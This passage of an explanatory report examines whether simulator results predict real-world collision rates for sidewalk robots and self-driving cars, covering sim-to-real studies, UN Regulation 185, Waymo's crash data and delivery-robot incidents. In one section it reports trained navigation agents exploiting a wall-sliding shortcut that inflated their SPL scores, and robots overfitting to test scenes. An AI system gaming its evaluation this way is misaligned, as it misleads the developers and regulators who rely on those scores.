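The scripts are meant to expose weaknesses under repeatable conditions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may lack realism. ORCA, which Wu and colleagues use in URBAN-SIM, has an advantage over replayed paths because it lets pedestrians and cyclists respond to the robot as it moves. But simulated pedestrians don't necessarily respond as people would, and the choice of reactive traffic alone changed one driving program's collision rate sixfold. Before using a collision count to predict a rate on real streets, testers could compare how often,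 and at what distance, simulated and filmed pedestrians give way.

### The same robot in a room and in its copy

Researchers can test whether a robot sees and moves realistically in a simulator by running the same software in a real place and in a digital copy of it. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this for indoor navigation in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned it with a 3D camera, and loaded the scan into Habitat, the indoor simulator that VLN-SAFE later used.

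Nine agents each made five trips in each of three obstacle arrangements and repeated every trip three times, for a total of 405 runs on a real wheeled robot and 405 in simulation. An agent succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

Kadian and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which they call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. If agent $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, and bars mark averages over the agents, it is

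$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}} .$$

A correlation coefficient of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Kadian and colleagues calculated the coefficient for success rate and for SPL, which scores each successful trip as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and each failure as 0.

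One group of researchers began with the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, which let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it. They then tried 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise. The combination that best predicted real-world behaviour had no sliding and no noise.

| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
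| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average simulated SPL (0.57 on the real robot) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

When the simulator let the robot slide along walls, all but one of the agents succeeded on nearly every trip, so their success rates barely differed. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall, and its success rates varied widely between agents. Turning sliding off made the simulated robot stop too.

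The improvement is large, but 0.844 is probably too optimistic as a forecast for another room or another set of agents. Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that agreed best with their real runs, then reported the agreement with those same runs. Nine agents are also too few for a precise estimate, and a conventional 95% interval around 0.844 extends from about 0.41 to 0.97. The simulator predicted best with no motor noise, which is odd because real motors are noisy. Kadian and colleagues take this as a sign that their noise model was wrong.

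Small defects in the simulated copy also matter. In one experiment, deleting 5% of the triangles that make up the scanned surfaces reduced the correlation between simulated and real results by 23%. Outdoor copies are often much rougher. UrbanVerse, by Liu and colleagues, reconstructs streets from video with an average position error of 1.4 metres per object. That error is small for a street 200 metres long and acceptable for generating varied training scenes, but it could move a bin from the edge of a sidewalk to the middle.

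Simulators can also underestimate how well a robot will perform. *GASE* (2026) describes a navigation model that succeeded less often in a scanned indoor scene than on the real robot, because the simulator treated collisions more strictly. A developer therefore can't correct for a simulator's errors by subtracting a fixed safety margin.

The indoor study by Kadian and colleagues gives no direct evidence about safety counts, because it compared success and path length rather than collisions, and nobody walked through the room. A street robot also faces delays that this kind of indoor test doesn't measure. SidewalkBench doesn't measure them either, because its simulator waits for each model's command.

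### What the robot will meet, and how often

Even a perfectly realistic simulation of each encounter wouldn't give the right collision rate if the encounters came in the wrong proportions. If a robot has $f_k$ encounters of type $k$ per kilometre and each leads to a collision with probability $p_k$, then

$$\text{collisions per km}=\sum_k f_k\,p_k .$$

A simulator can estimate $p_k$, the chance of a collision in an encounter of type $k$, but $f_k$, how often such encounters happen, has to come from real streets. At OpenPilot's collision rates in the scripted tests, ten encounters per kilometre would produce about 0.8 collisions per kilometre if nine people overtook it and one came head-on, but 7.4 if nine came head-on and one overtook it.

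The mix of encounters can also change which robot is safer. MIMIC hit fewer people than FlowPilot when they came from the side, but more when they came head-on. If those were the only two kinds of encounter, MIMIC would be safer as long as fewer than about 52% were head-on. Tests on a narrow path and at a busy corner could therefore give opposite rankings, each correct for its own site.

The usual way to improve coverage is to generate many different places. In UrbanVerse, Liu and colleagues trained robots on 1 to 32 street layouts, with five variants of each, and success in unseen test scenes rose as they added layouts. Robots trained on the same number of template-based scenes improved very little, so a large number of scenes doesn't guarantee much variety.

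Similarly, testing a robot on scenes from the same generator as its training scenes can make it look better than it is. The UrbanVerse robots did better on new scenes from the program that made their training scenes than on scenes designed by artists who hadn't seen the generated ones. SidewalkBench partly avoids this problem by using 100 generated environments, each 2 km square, and 11 scans of real street blocks. But it doesn't count signal violations, so even a perfect result on its long routes wouldn't show whether a robot obeys traffic lights.

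Training data matters too, because a robot is more likely to fail in situations its training didn't cover. When Liu and colleagues retrained ViNT on 300 hours of sidewalk data, its failures on SidewalkBench's long routes dropped from 25.24 to 1.24 per 100 m. OpenPilot had 1.80 failures per 100 m with the same amount of data and reached 0.68 only with 1,000 hours. The main difference between the bad and good models was therefore their training data rather than their design.

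### When a robot learns the test

A developer can raise a score without making the robot better, for example by stopping it before the dangerous part of a route. Training can also have this effect unintentionally. Kadian and colleagues found that simulated agents had learned to take a shortcut by driving into a wall at an angle and sliding around a corner. The program that calculated SPL then measured a straight line from start to finish, as if the agent had gone through the wall. A real robot that behaved the same way got stuck against the wall.

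As a check in UrbanVerse, Liu and colleagues trained robots directly on the ten artist-designed test scenes and then changed the routes. These robots succeeded in 26.5% of episodes, compared with 41.9% for the robot trained on 160 other scenes. The robots trained on the test scenes had apparently learned particular routes instead of general navigation.

However, training for a specific situation isn't always cheating. If a robot is bad at crosswalks, it makes sense to have it practise at them. SidewalkBench includes a small experiment on how much of the improvement carries over to a real street.

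Liu and colleagues retrained FlowPilot for two of the situations in which the models did worst. In one, the robot has to use a crosswalk while people cross from both directions. In the other, a pedestrian signals the robot to stop, and the robot succeeds if it stops within 3 metres in front of the pedestrian. For each situation, the researchers used an ORCA-based planner to produce 500 successful simulated demonstrations. They used these to retrain the parts of FlowPilot that choose its movements, and left the part that processes images unchanged.

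| Situation | Where | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk with pedestrians | Simulation | 13.6 | 69.0 |
| Crosswalk with pedestrians | Real robot | 0 | 40 |
| Stop gesture | Simulation | 0 | 49 |
| Stop gesture | Real robot | 0 | 50 |

The real-world improvements are encouraging because the robot practised only in simulation. But each real-world percentage comes from ten trials at two locations, so the 40% success rate at crosswalks means four successes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74% at crosswalks, and from 19% to 81% for the gesture. If the true crosswalk rate were 69%, as in simulation, the robot would succeed four times or fewer in about 6% of such experiments. This suggests, though not conclusively, that part of the crosswalk improvement didn't transfer to real streets.

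Liu and colleagues rightly caution that "a broad sim-to-real conclusion needs additional validation". A 40% success rate is far too low for a robot that crosses roads by itself. The experiment suggests that simulated practice can help on real streets, but not that the simulated score predicts the real one.

### Predicting the order and predicting the rate

A high correlation doesn't show that simulated and real rates are equal. If every robot's collision rate on the street were exactly ten times its rate in simulation, the Pearson correlation would still be 1, and the simulator would still rank the robots perfectly.

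*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains why the choice of measure matters even for rankings. The Pearson correlation can be unstable when all the robots perform about equally well in reality, and it doesn't directly measure whether they are in the right order. Spearman's correlation compares only the order. A third measure, mean maximum rank violation, also considers how much each mistake in the order costs. For each robot, it takes the largest real difference between that robot and any other that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and then averages over all $n$ robots:

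$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\;|r_i-r_j|\;\mathbf 1[\text{simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j] .$$

For the SPL scores that Kadian and colleagues report, this is about 0.11 with sliding on and 0.04 with it off. The five remaining mistakes were therefore mostly between agents of similar quality, which is reassuring for anyone trying to pick a good agent.

In SidewalkBench, the order of the nine models hardly changed between the generated and scanned scenes (Spearman correlation 0.93), but their collision rates did. All nine had more collisions per 100 m in the scanned scenes, and the average rose from 1.56 to 2.76. S2E's rate rose by only 7%, while CityWalker's almost tripled. If rates can differ this much between two simulated versions of a sidewalk, they could easily differ by as much again on a real one.

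The scanned figures also come from very little driving. They are all multiples of about 0.184 per 100 m, the rate that one event would give over about 540 m. OpenPilot's increase from 0.32 to 0.55 collisions per 100 m therefore seems to be based on only three collisions. All nine models got worse, which is stronger evidence than any one of these rates, although they all ran the same five routes.

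For UrbanVerse, Liu and colleagues ran the same robot software in the artist-designed scenes and on 16 real routes averaging 24.6 metres, three times each. The simulated scenes weren't copies of the real routes, so the comparison isn't matched like the indoor one. The table shows the results, in percent, for two training methods on a wheeled robot.

| Where the robot trained | Success, simulated | Success, real | Collision figure, simulated | Collision figure, real |
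|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanVerse | 41.9 | 77.1 | 35.5 | 22.9 |
| URBAN-SIM | 9.1 | 18.8 | 31.5 | 81.3 |

The two robots ranked in the same order on success in simulation and on the real routes, though both succeeded about twice as often on the real routes. Their order on collisions was reversed. The robot with the lower simulated collision figure did worse on the real routes, where it collided in 39 of its 48 runs.

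Part of the reversal may come from how collisions were measured. On the real routes, each robot's success and collision figures add up to about 100%, so the collision figure seems to be the share of runs with a collision. In simulation they add up to much less, so the figure may not mean the same thing. Another likely cause is that the robot from URBAN-SIM completed only 19.4% of its simulated routes on average, so it had less chance to hit anything. Whatever the reason, simulated tests can predict success on real streets without predicting collisions.

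The strongest recent correlations between simulated and real results come from tests of robot arms. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated results with 752 real attempts at picking up objects and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 across three tasks. Its simulated and real success rates were also nearly equal, which is better evidence about rates than a correlation alone.

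These results show that simulators can predict real performance well when the task is narrow and researchers can repeat it hundreds of times. A robot arm that fails to pick up a cup can try again a minute later, and the cup doesn't react to the robot as a pedestrian might. Street robots and cars are much harder to test this way, because researchers can't let them hit people to complete a set of matched trials, and collisions on real roads are so rare that comparing rates takes a great deal of driving.

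### What regulators ask of a simulator

Rules for self-driving cars are beginning to require manufacturers to justify their simulators as well as their simulated results. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One part, draft UN Regulation No. 185, isn't yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

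The draft global regulation for autonomous vehicles centres on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Simulation can supply some of the evidence, alongside tests on tracks and real roads. But the manufacturer must understand what its simulation tools can and can't show, and authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

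*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* gives the most detailed account of what this involves. London, who wrote it, works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and so has an interest in strict rules about simulation. London says manufacturers must document the assumptions and sources of uncertainty in their tools, estimate the numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft requires the quality of the simulation to be in proportion to the risk, but sets no minimum level of realism.

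Other provisions address coverage and tuning. A June 2026 proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to state the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Foretellix, another company that sells testing software, predicts in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that developers will have to define and measure how much of the intended driving conditions their scenarios cover. Under text that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the assessor may vary a scenario's starting conditions and other details to check that the manufacturer's evidence is representative. A car tuned to a fixed set of scenarios would probably do worse on the altered ones, as the robots trained on UrbanVerse's test scenes did on new routes.

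Regulators had already applied the idea to less ambitious systems. In the versions on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the UN regulation on driver assistance has an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual tools, and the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles set out criteria for judging results from such tools.

A simulator can predict braking distances well but pedestrians' behaviour badly, so it is reasonable not to fix a single accuracy threshold. Without one, though, a lot depends on each assessor's judgement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants at a UN workshop on replacing some physical tests with virtual ones hadn't yet settled how to define levels of credibility or how large the safety margins should be.

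Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of motor vehicles, so it probably won't apply to most sidewalk robots, but their developers could still follow the same procedure. Much of the documentation already exists for SidewalkBench. Liu and colleagues list the scripted pedestrians, the visual shortcuts in the generated scenes and the small number of real trials as limitations, and they say the simulator ignores each model's response time. The documentation mainly lacks an error estimate for the collision rate. To get one, Liu and colleagues could run several of the nine models on the real blocks they scanned, with a person ready to stop the robot, and compare the number of collisions that person had to prevent with the number in the simulated copy.

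## What real streets have recorded, and how much driving a safety claim needs

A robot that finishes a test without hitting anyone may be safe, or it may not have travelled far enough to have a collision. A formula called the rule of three gives the highest collision rate still plausible after a test with no collisions.

### How much a clean record proves

As with the safe success rate, a robot that collides at random, $\lambda$ times per kilometre on average, has a chance of $e^{-\lambda D}$ of covering $D$ kilometres cleanly. The rule of three finds the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

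$$e^{-\lambda D}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{D}\approx\frac{3}{D}.$$

A robot with an event rate above $3/D$ would drive distance $D$ without an event less than one time in twenty, so a clean record rules out those rates with 95% confidence, but it doesn't show that the true rate is close to zero.

SidewalkBench's long routes add up to 36.5 km. A robot that completed all of them without a collision could still have a collision rate as high as 3/36.5 per kilometre, or about one collision every 12 km. At that rate, it would hit something on about 15% of 2 km deliveries.

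None of the nine models came close to a perfect run. Even OpenPilot's rate of 0.32 collisions per 100 m amounts to more than 100 collisions over the full distance.

A robot that has had a collision must travel farther to support the same claim. The table gives the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the robot has fewer than one collision per 1,000 km.

| Collisions recorded | Upper bound on the rate | Distance needed |
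|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/D | 3,000 km |
| 1 | 4.7/D | 4,700 km |
| 3 | 7.8/D | 7,800 km |
| 10 | 17.0/D | 17,000 km |

These distances assume that the robot, its software and the streets stay the same. A company that changes its software every month can't simply add this year's kilometres to last year's, because an update may fix one fault and introduce another. Repeating a route also adds less evidence than the formula implies. A robot that has steered around a particular bin once will probably do it again, so ten runs over the same 36.5 km provide much less evidence than one run over 365 km of different streets.

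A developer could easily run a robot for millions of simulated kilometres on freshly generated streets. That would put a very tight bound on the collision rate in the simulator, but not on real streets.

### Why deaths take so many miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. They asked how far the cars would have to drive without a failure to show they are at least as safe as human drivers in the United States.

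| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is no worse than the human one, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove a car is safe by test driving alone before releasing it.

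The rarest events, such as deaths, take the most driving to measure, and people care about them most. Measuring minor crashes takes much less driving, but the results can't replace evidence about deaths unless the two rise and fall together. A car that avoids scrapes in car parks might still fail to see a pedestrian on an unlit road.

It isn't obvious what human collision rate sidewalk robots should be compared with, because pedestrians often bump into each other and nobody counts it. It may be fairer to compare a robot with the car or scooter that would otherwise have delivered the meal, but that comparison would have to include crashes on the road as well as collisions on the pavement.

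### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven about the distance that RAND calculated was needed. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as *Fortune* (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles on the same streets, they would have about 1,080 in 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about 194. Random variation could plausibly move Waymo's count up or down by about 27, which would put the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%. The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would fall just short of RAND's 275 million.

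The more important uncertainty is in the human benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues (2024), who worked at Waymo, describe how to build one in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data*. They count the passenger vehicles in police-recorded crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, including only the kinds of road its taxis use. They then divide that count by the miles such vehicles drove.

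Counting crashed vehicles gives a higher rate than counting crashes, because most crashes involve two cars. If 100 crashes involve 200 cars, and the city's cars drive a total of 50 million miles, there are two crashes per million miles but four crashed cars per million miles. The second figure measures an individual driver's risk. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the first figure would make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

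The police also don't hear about every crash, while Waymo's cars record theirs automatically. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Correcting for this multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. If the 2026 analysis used that correction, removing it would shrink the reduction from 82% to about 74%, which is still large.

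Crash rates depend on location too. Taxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where human drivers also crash more often per mile, so Waymo's later analyses weight the human crash data by where its cars drive. Without this weighting, the benchmark would include too many miles on quiet suburban roads, and Waymo would look worse than it should.

Some differences remain after these adjustments. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so it isn't the rate for a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo also did the analysis itself, but it publishes its mileage, which outsiders can compare with the crash reports that NHTSA releases. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused, so Waymo can't improve its result by arguing about fault.

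### Rules that the cars broke without crashing

A car can break a traffic rule without raising its crash rate. In late 2025, Austin's school district complained that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. NHTSA cited the district's count of 19 cases that school year, at least five of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo then recalled about 3,000 cars for another software update.

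The rule of three also applies to violations. If none of the 19 illegal passes injured anyone, we can rule out only an injury risk above about 15% per pass. Even a 1% risk would be too high, because the person in front of the bus may be a six-year-old. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026, but its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

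Both cases are consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's cars can crash much less often than human drivers and still handle a rare situation badly. But because the cars share software, one fault can make a whole fleet repeat a mistake that would usually be limited to one human driver. Regulators therefore have reason to count such violations before anyone is hurt.

### The Tallinn crash

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crosswalk against a red light in Tallinn, Estonia. A bus driver braked sharply to avoid it, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), which summarizes a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR.

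*Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) describes a bus hitting a delivery robot and pushing it across the road. A camera on the bus filmed the impact. Starship Technologies developed the robot, which belonged to the delivery company Bolt.

Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed a technical problem. 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Kaper's newspaper, gives the fullest account of his explanation. He said that it was dark and that an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic light had interfered with the robot's judgement. He also said that lights at the junction lined up from the robot's viewpoint, which made the signal harder to recognize, and that the robot's light sensor was not working properly.

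The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company, and when the first reports appeared, the police had not yet established what happened. It also explains only part of the failure. A pedestrian who misreads a signal will usually notice a bus coming and stop. The robot's check for traffic should have given it a second chance too, and Aaviksoo's reported remarks don't make clear why it didn't.

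Accounts also differ on what the robot did next. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported for ERR that it left before the police arrived. Tallinn's municipal bus company said that leaving without meeting the legal obligations of a party to an accident may be an offence. Aaviksoo denied that the robot had fled and, according to 凤凰网, said it stayed for about ten minutes and contacted a support team, which moved it off the road.

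### How a simulator would score it

RT-SAFE would log the Tallinn crash as one signal violation and one vehicle collision, then end the trip. SimWorld-Robotics would record one dynamic collision and at least one action that broke a traffic-light rule. Neither test counts injuries or simulates passengers inside a bus, so neither would record nine people falling over.

The scores would have been even less informative if the bus had stopped a few centimetres short of the robot. The passengers would still have fallen, but the log would contain only the violation. If the robot then finished its trip, its score under CARLA's current weights would be 71.4 instead of 47.6.

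A log of hard braking around the robot would distinguish a red-light crossing on an empty street from one that forces a bus into an emergency stop. It wouldn't predict nine injuries, because that number depends on how many passengers are standing and what they are holding on to. RT-SAFE's released vehicle can't be used to measure hard braking as designed, because it is set to drive along its lane at a fixed speed.

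The cause of the crash would be harder to reproduce in simulation than its consequences. A robot with a faulty light sensor would have to approach a traffic light in the dark with a bright advertisement behind it. A program that generates thousands of streets will never test these conditions if its signals always stand out clearly and its sensors always work. The simulated signal-violation rate could then be accurate for ordinary crossings but not account for the kind of crossing where people were hurt.

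In an earlier crash in Tallinn, in April 2020, a delivery robot struck the right wheel of a turning bus and nobody was hurt, according to Daily Baltic. A simulator would record one vehicle collision for each crash, so the vehicle-collision count is a poor measure of harm.

### Collisions with street furniture and people

Sidewalk robots have also hit fixed objects. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago and scattered glass over the sidewalk, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said "We made a mistake and we own it", according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. A short OECD summary, *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), mentions similar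 crashes in Chicago and Valence, with no reported injuries.

A simulator would record the Serve crash as one static collision, the same as a light bump against a bin. Most simulators would also model the shelter as a solid block, so the robot would stop at the glass and no shards would fall on the sidewalk. In the real crash, the breaking glass could have badly cut anyone sitting behind it.

A collision in West Hollywood shows how much the counting rules from the simulated tests would matter in practice. In September 2025, a man on a mobility scooter collided with a Serve robot that had moved into his path and stopped. The robot would not be at fault under nuPlan's exemption for stopped vehicles, but a plain count would include the collision, and so would most people who watched the video.

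*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) also describes the other case, a lawsuit in Arizona. A 73-year-old woman alleges that a Starship robot pushed her to the ground and then rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If the allegation is true, a count of people struck would be 1, while a count of contacts would be several. The repeated contacts would be an important part of the harm here, but in RT-SAFE they may only mean that a simulated pedestrian got stuck against the robot.

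These cases show that such collisions happen, but not how often. News outlets report a robot smashing a bus shelter, but usually not one bruising somebody's ankle. Their reports therefore give only a minimum count, and the undercount is probably largest for the minor collisions that simulators record most often.

### What operators must report

In the United States, companies that operate self-driving cars must report crashes to NHTSA under an order first issued in 2021. The June 2025 version gives them five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is hit while walking or cycling. They report less serious ones monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports but not how far each fleet has driven, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road.

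Sidewalk robots probably fall outside that order, because US law defines a motor vehicle as one made mainly for use on public streets, roads and highways, and these robots are made mainly for sidewalks. That leaves reporting largely to states and cities, whose rules differ. There appears to be no national record of sidewalk-robot collisions comparable to NHTSA's for cars.

In Estonia, the bus company's statement treats the robot's operator as having the same duties as anyone else involved in a traffic accident. Those duties can lead the police to learn of a crash with a bus, but they are less likely to produce a record when a robot knocks into a pedestrian who gets up and walks away.

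The figures that delivery companies publish are hard to turn into rates. Starship reports more than ten million deliveries on its website, according to 凤凰网, but a delivery may cover 300 metres or 3 kilometres. Serve, a publicly traded company, tells investors how many robots it has in service and how many hours a day they are available. Those hours include time spent parked waiting for orders, so they aren't a good measure of exposure either.

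After an incident with one of its robots, Coco said that it had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and that this was "the first incident of this kind", according to GRASP Lab. One event in a million miles is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about one in 40 million miles to one in 180,000. The phrase "of this kind" also excludes other types of incident, such as the one in January 2026 when a passenger train in Miami hit a Coco robot that had stopped on the tracks.

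A million miles would support a useful claim about injuries if Coco published a complete count. If there were no injuries in that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of three per million miles, or about one in 270,000 deliveries of 2 km. If there were ten, the upper bound would be 17 per million miles, or about one in 47,000 deliveries. Without the count, people outside the company can't tell which case is closer to the truth.
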